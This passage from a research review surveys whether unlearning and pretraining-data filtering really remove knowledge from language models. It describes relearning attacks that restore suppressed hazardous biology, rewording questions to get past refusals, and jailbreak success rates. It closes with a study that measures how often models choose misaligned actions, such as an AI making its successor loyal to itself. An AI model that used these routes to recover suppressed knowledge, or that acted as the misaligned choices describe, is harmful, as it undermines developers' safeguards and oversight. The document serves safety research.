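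Refusal training did produce a frequency effect in OLMo-7B, which afterwards did worse on rare capitals and rare Wikipedia facts than on common ones, on both tests. OLMo had almost certainly seen "I don't know" many times in pretraining, which fits the team's explanation of the exception. The tests also differed. A rephrased question is much closer to the unlearning data than an unfinished biography is, so the OLMo result may partly reflect how well refusals carry over to new wordings. If so, they carry over less well for common facts, and a user might get past a refusal just by rewording the question.

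Neither result applies directly to the safety training of released models. Developers teach those models to refuse a kind of request rather than questions about a list of facts, and they often use preference training, in which the unwanted answer does appear in the loss. The results are still the closest available evidence on frequency and refusal, and they suggest that refusal training is a poor way to remove knowledge at any frequency.

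### Memorised text

Earlier work had already found that some of the passages a model can recite are harder to unlearn than others. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) took 32 passages of 200 tokens each from the Pile, the corpus used to pretrain the GPT-Neo models. They defined memorisation as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scores about 33% on average even on unseen text, because some words are easy to guess.

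They applied gradient ascent until the 32 passages had an average score of 33% or less, the usual criterion for successful unlearning. Five passages still scored above 60%, and eight had dropped below 10%. Very low scores are also a problem, because an attacker may notice that the model avoids those passages unusually strongly. To fix this, they checked every passage after each round of training and continued only with those still above a limit.

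Bărbulescu and Triantafillou did not measure how often each passage occurred in the Pile. They expected some variation because some passages contain more common phrases, which is at least compatible with the frequency account. But all 32 passages were easy to extract before unlearning, so memorisation alone does not predict which passages will resist unlearning.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

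Much unlearning research uses facts the researchers added by fine-tuning, because invented facts are easy to control. Recent studies of models that handle both images and text found that such facts are unusually easy to remove.

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-v1.5-13B facts about 100 fictional people, then made it unlearn 50 of them. In a separate experiment, they made the original model unlearn facts about 20 celebrities that it had already learned well. Accuracy on the targets fell in both cases. But unlearning the fictional people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the fictional people but does not list it for the celebrities. Changing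 more of the weights could do more damage regardless of how the model learned the facts.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by matching real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then running the same unlearning method with the same settings on each. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

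They also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost by going back to the model as it was before fine-tuning. With pretrained knowledge there is no such earlier version to restore. If a score for the target knowledge has to fall by $\gamma$, they prove that, under certain assumptions, the score for other knowledge falls by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

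where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. This is above zero only when $\gamma$ is larger than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, so the guarantee covers substantial forgetting and not slight forgetting. The bound doesn't contain the number of times the model saw a fact. Frequency could matter through the constants, for instance if common facts are more entangled with other knowledge, but the proposition doesn't show that they are.

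The gap between pretrained and fine-tuned facts in these studies could reflect frequency, since pretraining involves far more text than fine-tuning. But pretrained facts also tend to be older, appear in more wordings and have more connections to other facts, and any of these could explain the gap. The comparison is more useful as a warning that testing unlearning on facts researchers recently added may make it look more thorough than it is. The small-model experiment of Krishnan and colleagues largely avoids this problem because the biographies were part of training from the beginning.

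### Whether information leaves the weights

Krishnan and colleagues measured only suppression, so evidence on how facts return has to come from other studies.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the answer to a question could have been either 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, someone who examines the weights afterwards should be unable to tell which it was. In symbols,

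$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning and $I$ measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers use an attack instead. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. As in benign relearning, the retraining data don't state the tested answers, so any recovery suggests that the information was still in the weights.

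Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, retraining it on 628 facts and testing it on 157. The pretrained facts were dates of 20th-century events, answers to exam questions on many subjects, and answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on material to keep, training on random wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the network's internal activity on the targeted subjects. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model retrained the same way.

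The questions have four options, so guessing alone gives a score of about 25%. If the original model scored 80%, complete removal of the knowledge would leave a ratio of 25/80, or 31%, and a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores would show that roughly 83% of the original knowledge remains.

The results were different for random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. The ratio was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. The method of unlearning therefore matters as well as the origin of the facts, though Deeb and Roger caution that they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

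They also built a model that they knew still contained the information. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly brought the targeted ones back to 83%, so the attack can detect hidden facts even when unlearning has hidden only some of the birthdays.

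None of this separates common facts from rare ones. Llama 3's pretraining corpus isn't public, so nobody outside Meta can check whether the few facts that failed to return were rare. But if almost every fact returns, frequency can have only a small effect on which ones do.

### What kind of training brings facts back

Unlearned knowledge can return after fine-tuning on data from outside the forgotten set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then fine-tuned it on general text from public articles. They checked that this text contained no direct answers to their test questions. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. In one version that used gradient ascent, the average grade fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after unlearning and rose to 5.2 after fine-tuning.

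Their explanation was that related text cues the unlearned facts, and a later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm that training on closer topics causes more recovery. Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in that benchmark. Its training sets differed in size, so a single pass gave some models more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every model the same number of updates and recorded its best score, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as related text.

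They then tested sentence structure directly, using TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They first made the model unlearn ten of these authors. The target questions were about an author's full name, such as the name of the one born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One training set contained other questions about the same people, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei, so it shared the form of the target questions but none of the people.

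They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "born in Oslo" and "born in Lima" differ in 4 of 12 characters and score 0.67. On average, the set with the same form scored 0.45 against the target questions, and the set with the same people scored 0.23.

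Training on the set with the same form as the targets brought back more names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even prolonged training on questions about the same people recovered nothing, although those questions contained the forgotten names. But training on name questions about strangers restored the names within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues also found that training on questions of the same form changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the targets.

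If unlearning mainly teaches a model not to answer a certain form of question, training it to answer that form again would undo the unlearning for everyone at once. Their remedy, rephrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning, fits this explanation because it made the names much harder to recover. Huang and colleagues similarly found that safety training lasts longer when the safe replies are varied.

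How often a fact appears in the pretraining corpus can't predict this kind of recovery on its own, because the recovery depends on how closely the later fine-tuning data resembles the unlearning data. Two facts that appear equally often could return at very different speeds if only one of them has the same form as the fine-tuning data.

Song and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by measuring the network's internals. Models that kept more access to their forgotten facts needed fewer updates to recover them, with a correlation of −0.70 across models. But the same measure couldn't predict which facts would return, since it distinguished them from the rest only 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. They suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest.

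The frequency of a single fact would then explain less. But this isn't a test of frequency, because TOFU has the same number of questions about every author, so the model saw the facts roughly equally often.

### How much faster a once-learned fact returns

A fact may also return quickly because the model is familiar with its words. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separates this familiarity from knowledge of the fact. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 576 invented facts. One of these was that a creature called Myrorak has the element zoridium. One version of the model learned this fact. A control version saw Myrorak in an unrelated statement and saw zoridium as the element of something else. A third version learned the wrong element for Myrorak.

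All versions then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made them forget part of what they had learned. Zhou took the models after 100 steps of this, taught them the correct facts, and measured the rise in the log-odds of the right answer over the first 16 updates. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

Facts that the model had learned before gained 0.177 nats more than the controls, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.19. This advantage appeared in all three runs. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage over the controls, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. In a rougher comparison with completely new facts, earlier learning saved about 0.7 of the roughly 4 updates needed, or 18%.

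This effect is real but small, perhaps because a new fact takes so few updates to teach that few can be saved. Luo and colleagues found a larger advantage for some deleted grammar rules, though it disappeared after enough fine-tuning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also reports a large gap, with a model unlearned with RMU recovering in 50 fine-tuning steps, against 350 for a model whose pretraining data had been strictly filtered.

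These comparisons are all between some earlier learning and either less or none. None of them shows that a fact the model saw 1,000 times returns faster than one it saw ten times. Zhou's models also forgot through ordinary training on other material, and deliberate unlearning may leave different traces.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to vary how often pretraining text states a fact and then measure how fast the fact returns after unlearning. The closest is a small experiment in which Hu and colleagues varied repetition in fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 2 7B on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They then unlearned the names until the model never produced the pair, and retrained it on text that ended at "Anthony". The table gives the share of tests in which the model produced the pair again.

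| Retraining | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

This is exactly the pattern the frequency account predicts, and all the models started from 0%. But the result comes from one pair of names. The repeated pair was also part of the text that the model unlearned, so the amount of unlearning may have changed along with the amount of learning. The tests also put "Anthony" after new lists of names. A model trained on the pair once could have memorised that one list without learning to produce "Mark" after "Anthony" anywhere else, leaving nothing to recover.

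*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied ordinary forgetting, using 43 codes from a catalogue of gene functions that a model already knew before fine-tuning. Corpus frequency did not significantly predict which codes the model lost, but the model was less likely to lose codes that were in the fine-tuning data. With only 43 facts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it did not measure whether lost facts returned.

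A direct test could combine the invented biographies of Krishnan and colleagues with Zhou's controls. Researchers would pretrain a model on biographies repeated different numbers of times, such as 1, 10 and 100, make it unlearn them, fine-tune it on other people's biographies, and compare the gains with those for people the model had never seen. The difficult part would be suppressing all the facts equally before fine-tuning. Common facts probably need more unlearning to reach the same score, and Hu and colleagues found that further unlearning makes recovery harder. The extra unlearning could slow the return of common facts and hide the effect of repetition, so researchers would have to vary the amount of unlearning separately from the number of repetitions.

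## Models pretrained without hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained some models on ordinary text and others on text without biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They then tried to teach the second group the missing knowledge. Researchers who unlearn facts from a released model can't change its pretraining corpus in this way.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a general web corpus. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, contained a higher share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. Filtering shrinks a corpus, so the filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total.

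### How the filter works

To build a keyword list, the team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The strong filter deletes every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing a small classifier rechecks each flagged document and keeps those that look harmless, so only 4.96% of the annealing documents were removed. Even using the classifier in both phases added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

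In a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter also removes a lot of harmless biology.

### What the filtered models know

The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can answer many of the questions correctly without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three released models scored between 50% and 55% when the team showed them only the options.

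O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options side by side. For each option, they computed the probability the model gave it as an answer, adjusted for length, and counted the option with the highest as the model's choice.

| Filter | 868 questions, options shown | 1,076 questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
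|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with no clear loss of general ability. When the options were shown, they scored about 9 or 10 points above guessing, a little over half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead.

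Some of that may be real knowledge, from text that the filter missed or from general biology, and some is probably test-taking skill. When the team trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, their scores often went up, even though the false text couldn't have taught them the right answers. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the questions. The low scores don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the format, since extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models by the same 2 points.

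### Putting the knowledge back

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This is one of the most durable safeguards developers can add after pretraining. It trains a small set of added weights so that the model's internal activity on harmful text becomes unrelated to what it was before, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. Before any attack on the weights, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well.

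They then fine-tuned all the models on papers about the target subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. (Attacks that altered the network's internal activity directly were more successful against filtering, at least when the model could see the options.)

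The team also fine-tuned the models in the same way on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. This comparison is cleaner because, as in benign relearning, the new text couldn't teach the missing knowledge.

The attack measures how fast a safeguard comes undone in the model with circuit breaking, but it measures how fast the filtered models learn a new subject, because they have no safeguard to undo. An attacker may care only about the total effort, and here filtering has an advantage. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which is cheap, but suitable text may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create.

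### Presence and dose

These experiments are the clearest causal evidence that the presence of some content in pretraining matters. The models had the same design and amount of training, so neither size nor better safety training can explain the difference.

These models are much weaker evidence on dose, meaning how much of the content the corpus holds. The comparison is between a subject at its natural frequency and almost none of it, and the three accounts predict much the same result in that case. If the keyword list catches 98% of target documents, about one in fifty remains. The remaining share may be higher, since the test set contained mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and web pages are more varied. With only these two frequencies to compare, we can learn little about whether a topic with 10,000 documents is harder to suppress than one with 1,000.

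The filter also removes more than the target content. The strong filter removed about 35 million of the corpus's roughly 410 million documents from the pretraining phase alone. Much of this was general biology, which might help a model learn the target subjects later. An attacker may therefore have to teach the filtered models basic concepts as well as the dangerous details.

The weak filter kept nearly half of the annealing documents that the strong filter removed, yet the two models scored about the same. The weakly filtered model did slightly better with the answer options shown and slightly worse with them hidden, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The classifier had judged most of the extra documents harmless, so removing them seems to have made little difference to what the model knew. This doesn't settle how much general biology helps an attacker, because both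 filters removed the same documents from the much larger pretraining phase.

The team also released a model with an even weaker filter, which removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. This model would be a useful intermediate case, but they didn't attack it.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use information in the prompt even if it didn't learn it in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences they tested worked.

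Pretraining frequency can't predict whether an attack will succeed when the attacker supplies the hazardous text. The practical danger depends on how hard that text is to find, since anyone who can find it can also read it without the model. Filtering pretraining data also appears to work less well against propensities such as toxicity than against hazardous knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

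Deleting whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a document-level classifier flagged as medical, half of the tokens weren't medical.

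The experiments tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. In masking, the model still reads them but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model can't read them either.

They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For the largest models, the answer was about a thirtieth of the computing power actually used with document filtering, and less than a 7,000th with token removal. They increased parameters and training text in proportion, and computing power is roughly proportional to the product of the two. Since $\sqrt{7000} \approx 84$, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1/84 as many parameters, trained on 1/84 as much text. In one example, a filtered model gave bullying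 and social media as causes of botulism.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until each model matched the unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model that had undergone RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the target subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

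The unlearned model started with by far the worst predictions of medical text, but it recovered most of the way within a few training steps. A developer who chose the model that appeared to have the least medical knowledge would have chosen the one that was easiest to restore.

Masking and removal use the same classifier, and neither trains the model to predict the flagged tokens. But the masked model, which could still read those tokens, recovered with less than a quarter as much fine-tuning as the removal model. Rathi and Radford had expected that a model might form useful representations of medical words just by reading them. If so, how often a model is trained to predict some content only partly explains how easily it can be taught that content later.

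Token removal also made refusal easier to teach. After training to refuse medical questions and answer others, the model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. This fits the idea that unfamiliar content is easier to suppress. But the model with masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that token removal lets a model learn a simple rule, to refuse when it sees words it hasn't trained on.

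### When some text slips through

No filter is perfect, and its mistakes produce something close to a dose experiment. Rathi and Radford made their filter worse on purpose by flipping some of its labels at random. Its effectiveness fell steeply with the first extra errors and then levelled off. They describe the relationship as a power law, in which raising the error rate from 11% to 22% would weaken the filter by the same factor as raising it from 22% to 44%. (Flipping labels also removes some non-medical tokens, so the amount of medical text isn't the only thing that changes.)

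In a related experiment, models trained on unfiltered data at first, and the filter was switched on later. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of medical text from the effect of its timing, since a model that sees medical text only early in training has time to forget some of it.

These results support a limited version of the frequency account. Small amounts of text make a large difference to what a model learns, and further text adds less and less. Frequency should then matter most for rare subjects, where it determines whether the model learns the material at all, and least for subjects common enough that the model knows them well. A filter's success therefore also depends on how common the subject was before filtering. If a filter misses 2% of documents, a subject with a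 million documents still has 20,000 left, far more than a subject that started with 1,000.

It is less clear whether the number of leaked documents matters or their share of the corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a corpus. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. If leaks work the same way, filters will have to become more accurate as corpora grow. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend over the range they tested. Their largest models trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so about 30 times as many medical tokens should have slipped through the filter. The filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the filter's relative effect increased. They warn that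 this trend could reverse in much larger models that can learn from a handful of examples.

The evidence above concerns learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests more directly how leaks affect recovery, using models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of the tokens. This left biology in articles on neighbouring subjects, so a stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did.

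| Pretraining text | How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia | Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| No biology articles | Filtering only | 85 million |
| No biology or neighbouring subjects | Filtering only | 92 million |
| All of Wikipedia | Confining biology to removable weights | 92 million |

The biology that got through the looser filter shortened recovery by only about 8%. Rathi and Radford found a much larger difference between document filtering and token removal, almost ninefold in the fine-tuning needed, but part of it came from whether the model could read medical words. The stricter Wikipedia filter probably let some biology through as well, and nobody measured how much text got through either filter.

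The researchers also did not suppress the leaked knowledge before the attack. The filtered models had a head start in learning biology, so the result shows how leaks affect later learning. To test how leaks affect the undoing of safety training, the researchers would have had to make the models unlearn the leaked material first.

### Same exposure, different recovery

The last row of the table is more informative about the three accounts than the leaks are, because that model trained on all the biology in Wikipedia yet took as long to recover as the model trained on the least.

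The method reserves a small part of the network for the target subject. Training on text labelled as being about that subject changes only the reserved weights. For text known to be harmless, the developers switch off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text can change any of the weights. At the end of training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

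This method also works well when the labels are incomplete. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested it by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. An ordinary filter would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the training data.

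This seems to be because the labelled text makes the reserved weights good at Spanish early on, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes the same weights. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

Two models can therefore be trained on the same text equally often and differ greatly in how easily the knowledge returns. After full exposure to biology, the model with removable weights needed seven times as much fine-tuning to recover the knowledge as the model with RMU. The representation account predicts this, since the first method deletes the weights that hold the knowledge, while RMU mostly disrupts their use. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of removable weights, because that model was also a little worse at predicting text in general. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that were equally poor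 at predicting text, its later recovery was similar to that of the model with the looser filter.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, reached a similar result by training models with different histories to behave the same way. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. As a control, they trained a network with random weights to copy the same outputs.

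All three models now seemed equally incapable in Korean, which makes this a fairer test of recovery than most. When fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The same difference appeared between models that had and hadn't previously learned multiplication and division, so past exposure had left something in the weights that didn't show in the outputs.

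In practice, nobody has a model completely free of the unwanted knowledge to copy, so the team tried ordinary unlearning followed by distillation, which means training a new network to imitate an old one. They used unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The distilled networks relearned Korean more slowly than the unlearned originals, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. Distillation used the unlabelled pretraining text, including the Korean, but the outputs the fresh network learned to imitate contained little useful information about the language. A count of the Korean tokens it processed would therefore badly overestimate how much Korean it could recover.

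The quality of the original unlearning still matters. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for a method that made the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The copy of the RMU model also relearned faster, presumably because it could learn from the remaining correct outputs.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights with

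$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to give up. With $\alpha$ at 0 the model is unchanged, and with both numbers at 1 it is a fresh network. At their strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one pretrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

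The pretraining corpus was the same at every value of $\alpha$, so pretraining frequency can't explain why more damaged models relearned more slowly. How much of the old network survived is a better explanation, though the more damaged models also needed more training to repair. Korean made up half of the pretraining text, far more than any real hazard would. A subject with a tiny share of the corpus may leave less for an attacker to recover.

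## Models pretrained on more or less harmful behaviour

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that as the share of abusive text in pretraining grew, their models became more toxic, but remedies for toxicity also worked better on them, up to a point. The frequency account predicts the opposite, that a model pretrained on more abusive text will be harder to make polite.

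### Adding 4chan to the corpus

They pretrained OLMo-1B models on web pages from C4, a corpus that its makers had cleaned of most offensive material, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of 5%, training two models on each mixture with different random seeds. Adding 4chan posts therefore raised both the number and the share of toxic tokens, and increased the size of the whole mixture from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

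To measure toxicity, the team had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups of people, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to bring out toxic endings. An automatic rater scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

The simplest remedy was a prompt asking for respectful output. The team also tried preference training, which changes the weights, and steering, which alters the network's internal activity as it generates text, without changing the weights. To steer the network, they looked for directions in that activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity of 30 of the network's 384 attention heads (parts that carry information from one word to another) towards the harmless side.

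The table compares the model pretrained without 4chan text to the one pretrained with 10%, the share at which steering worked best. It shows the loss on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the remedy did more damage.

| Remedy | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
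| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

At equal strength, steering reduced toxicity much more in the model pretrained on 4chan data, but it usually did more damage too. A fairer comparison is between medium steering on the 4chan model and strong steering on the clean one, which give similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

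The result for preference training is more convincing and more relevant, since developers use preference training to make released models safe. The two models had nearly the same loss afterwards, but the ToxiGen score fell by 22 points in the 4chan model and by less than 3 in the clean one. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning left a much smaller gap, with final scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

The benefit levelled off once 4chan made up 10% to 15% of the pretraining text, and then shrank. At 20%, the ToxiGen score after preference training was 29.3, still well below the clean model's 38.9.

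The team also attacked the models with jailbreak prompts optimised by a computer search, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point gap with strong steering is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. Strong steering also considerably damaged the 4chan model's writing, which may have caused some attacks to fail.

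### Why more toxic text might help

Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model which has seen more toxicity represents it more distinctly. Networks often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal activity. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and pushing along one also moves the network along others. The team defines the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

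$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. At 0.8, pushing 10 units away from toxicity also moves the network 8 units along some other concept, which is how detoxifying a model could damage unrelated abilities.

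They tested the idea on a tiny network with 4 dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources with four sequences each, making 12 features in all. With 12 directions in 4 dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}} \approx 0.43.$$

The team varied the amount of data from one source. When there was little data from that source, its features were more entangled than the other features. As the amount increased, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

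This combines the frequency and representation accounts. The model represents more frequent content better, which unexpectedly makes that content easier to suppress.

The evidence from the OLMo models is less direct. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of single attention heads. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text in its pretraining data than in the clean one. But the 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the most accurate heads.

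All the added toxicity came from 4chan, a forum with its own slang and habits, so the "toxic" direction may partly represent features of 4chan posts rather than toxicity. Toxicity in an ordinary corpus is spread across comment sections, novels, song lyrics and other sources, and adding more of it might not produce such a distinct representation.

### Text about how AI systems behave

A model may also learn from its pretraining text how an AI system is likely to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues as the baseline. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a phase they call midtraining.

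They measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that each offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time.

For 2,671 of the questions, they had other language models write thousands of documents in which an AI system faces a similar choice, with one set showing it acting well and another showing it acting badly. They added one set or the other at about 1% of the tokens, either throughout pretraining and midtraining or only in midtraining. In another version, the documents made up half of an extra billion tokens added at the very end. They also trained a model on a corpus with almost everything about AI removed. All the models then went through the same instruction and preference training.

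| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment text added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misalignment text at the end only | 74% | 43% |
| Alignment text added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Alignment text in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
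| Alignment text at the end only | 1% | 9% |

(The last column is for a prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

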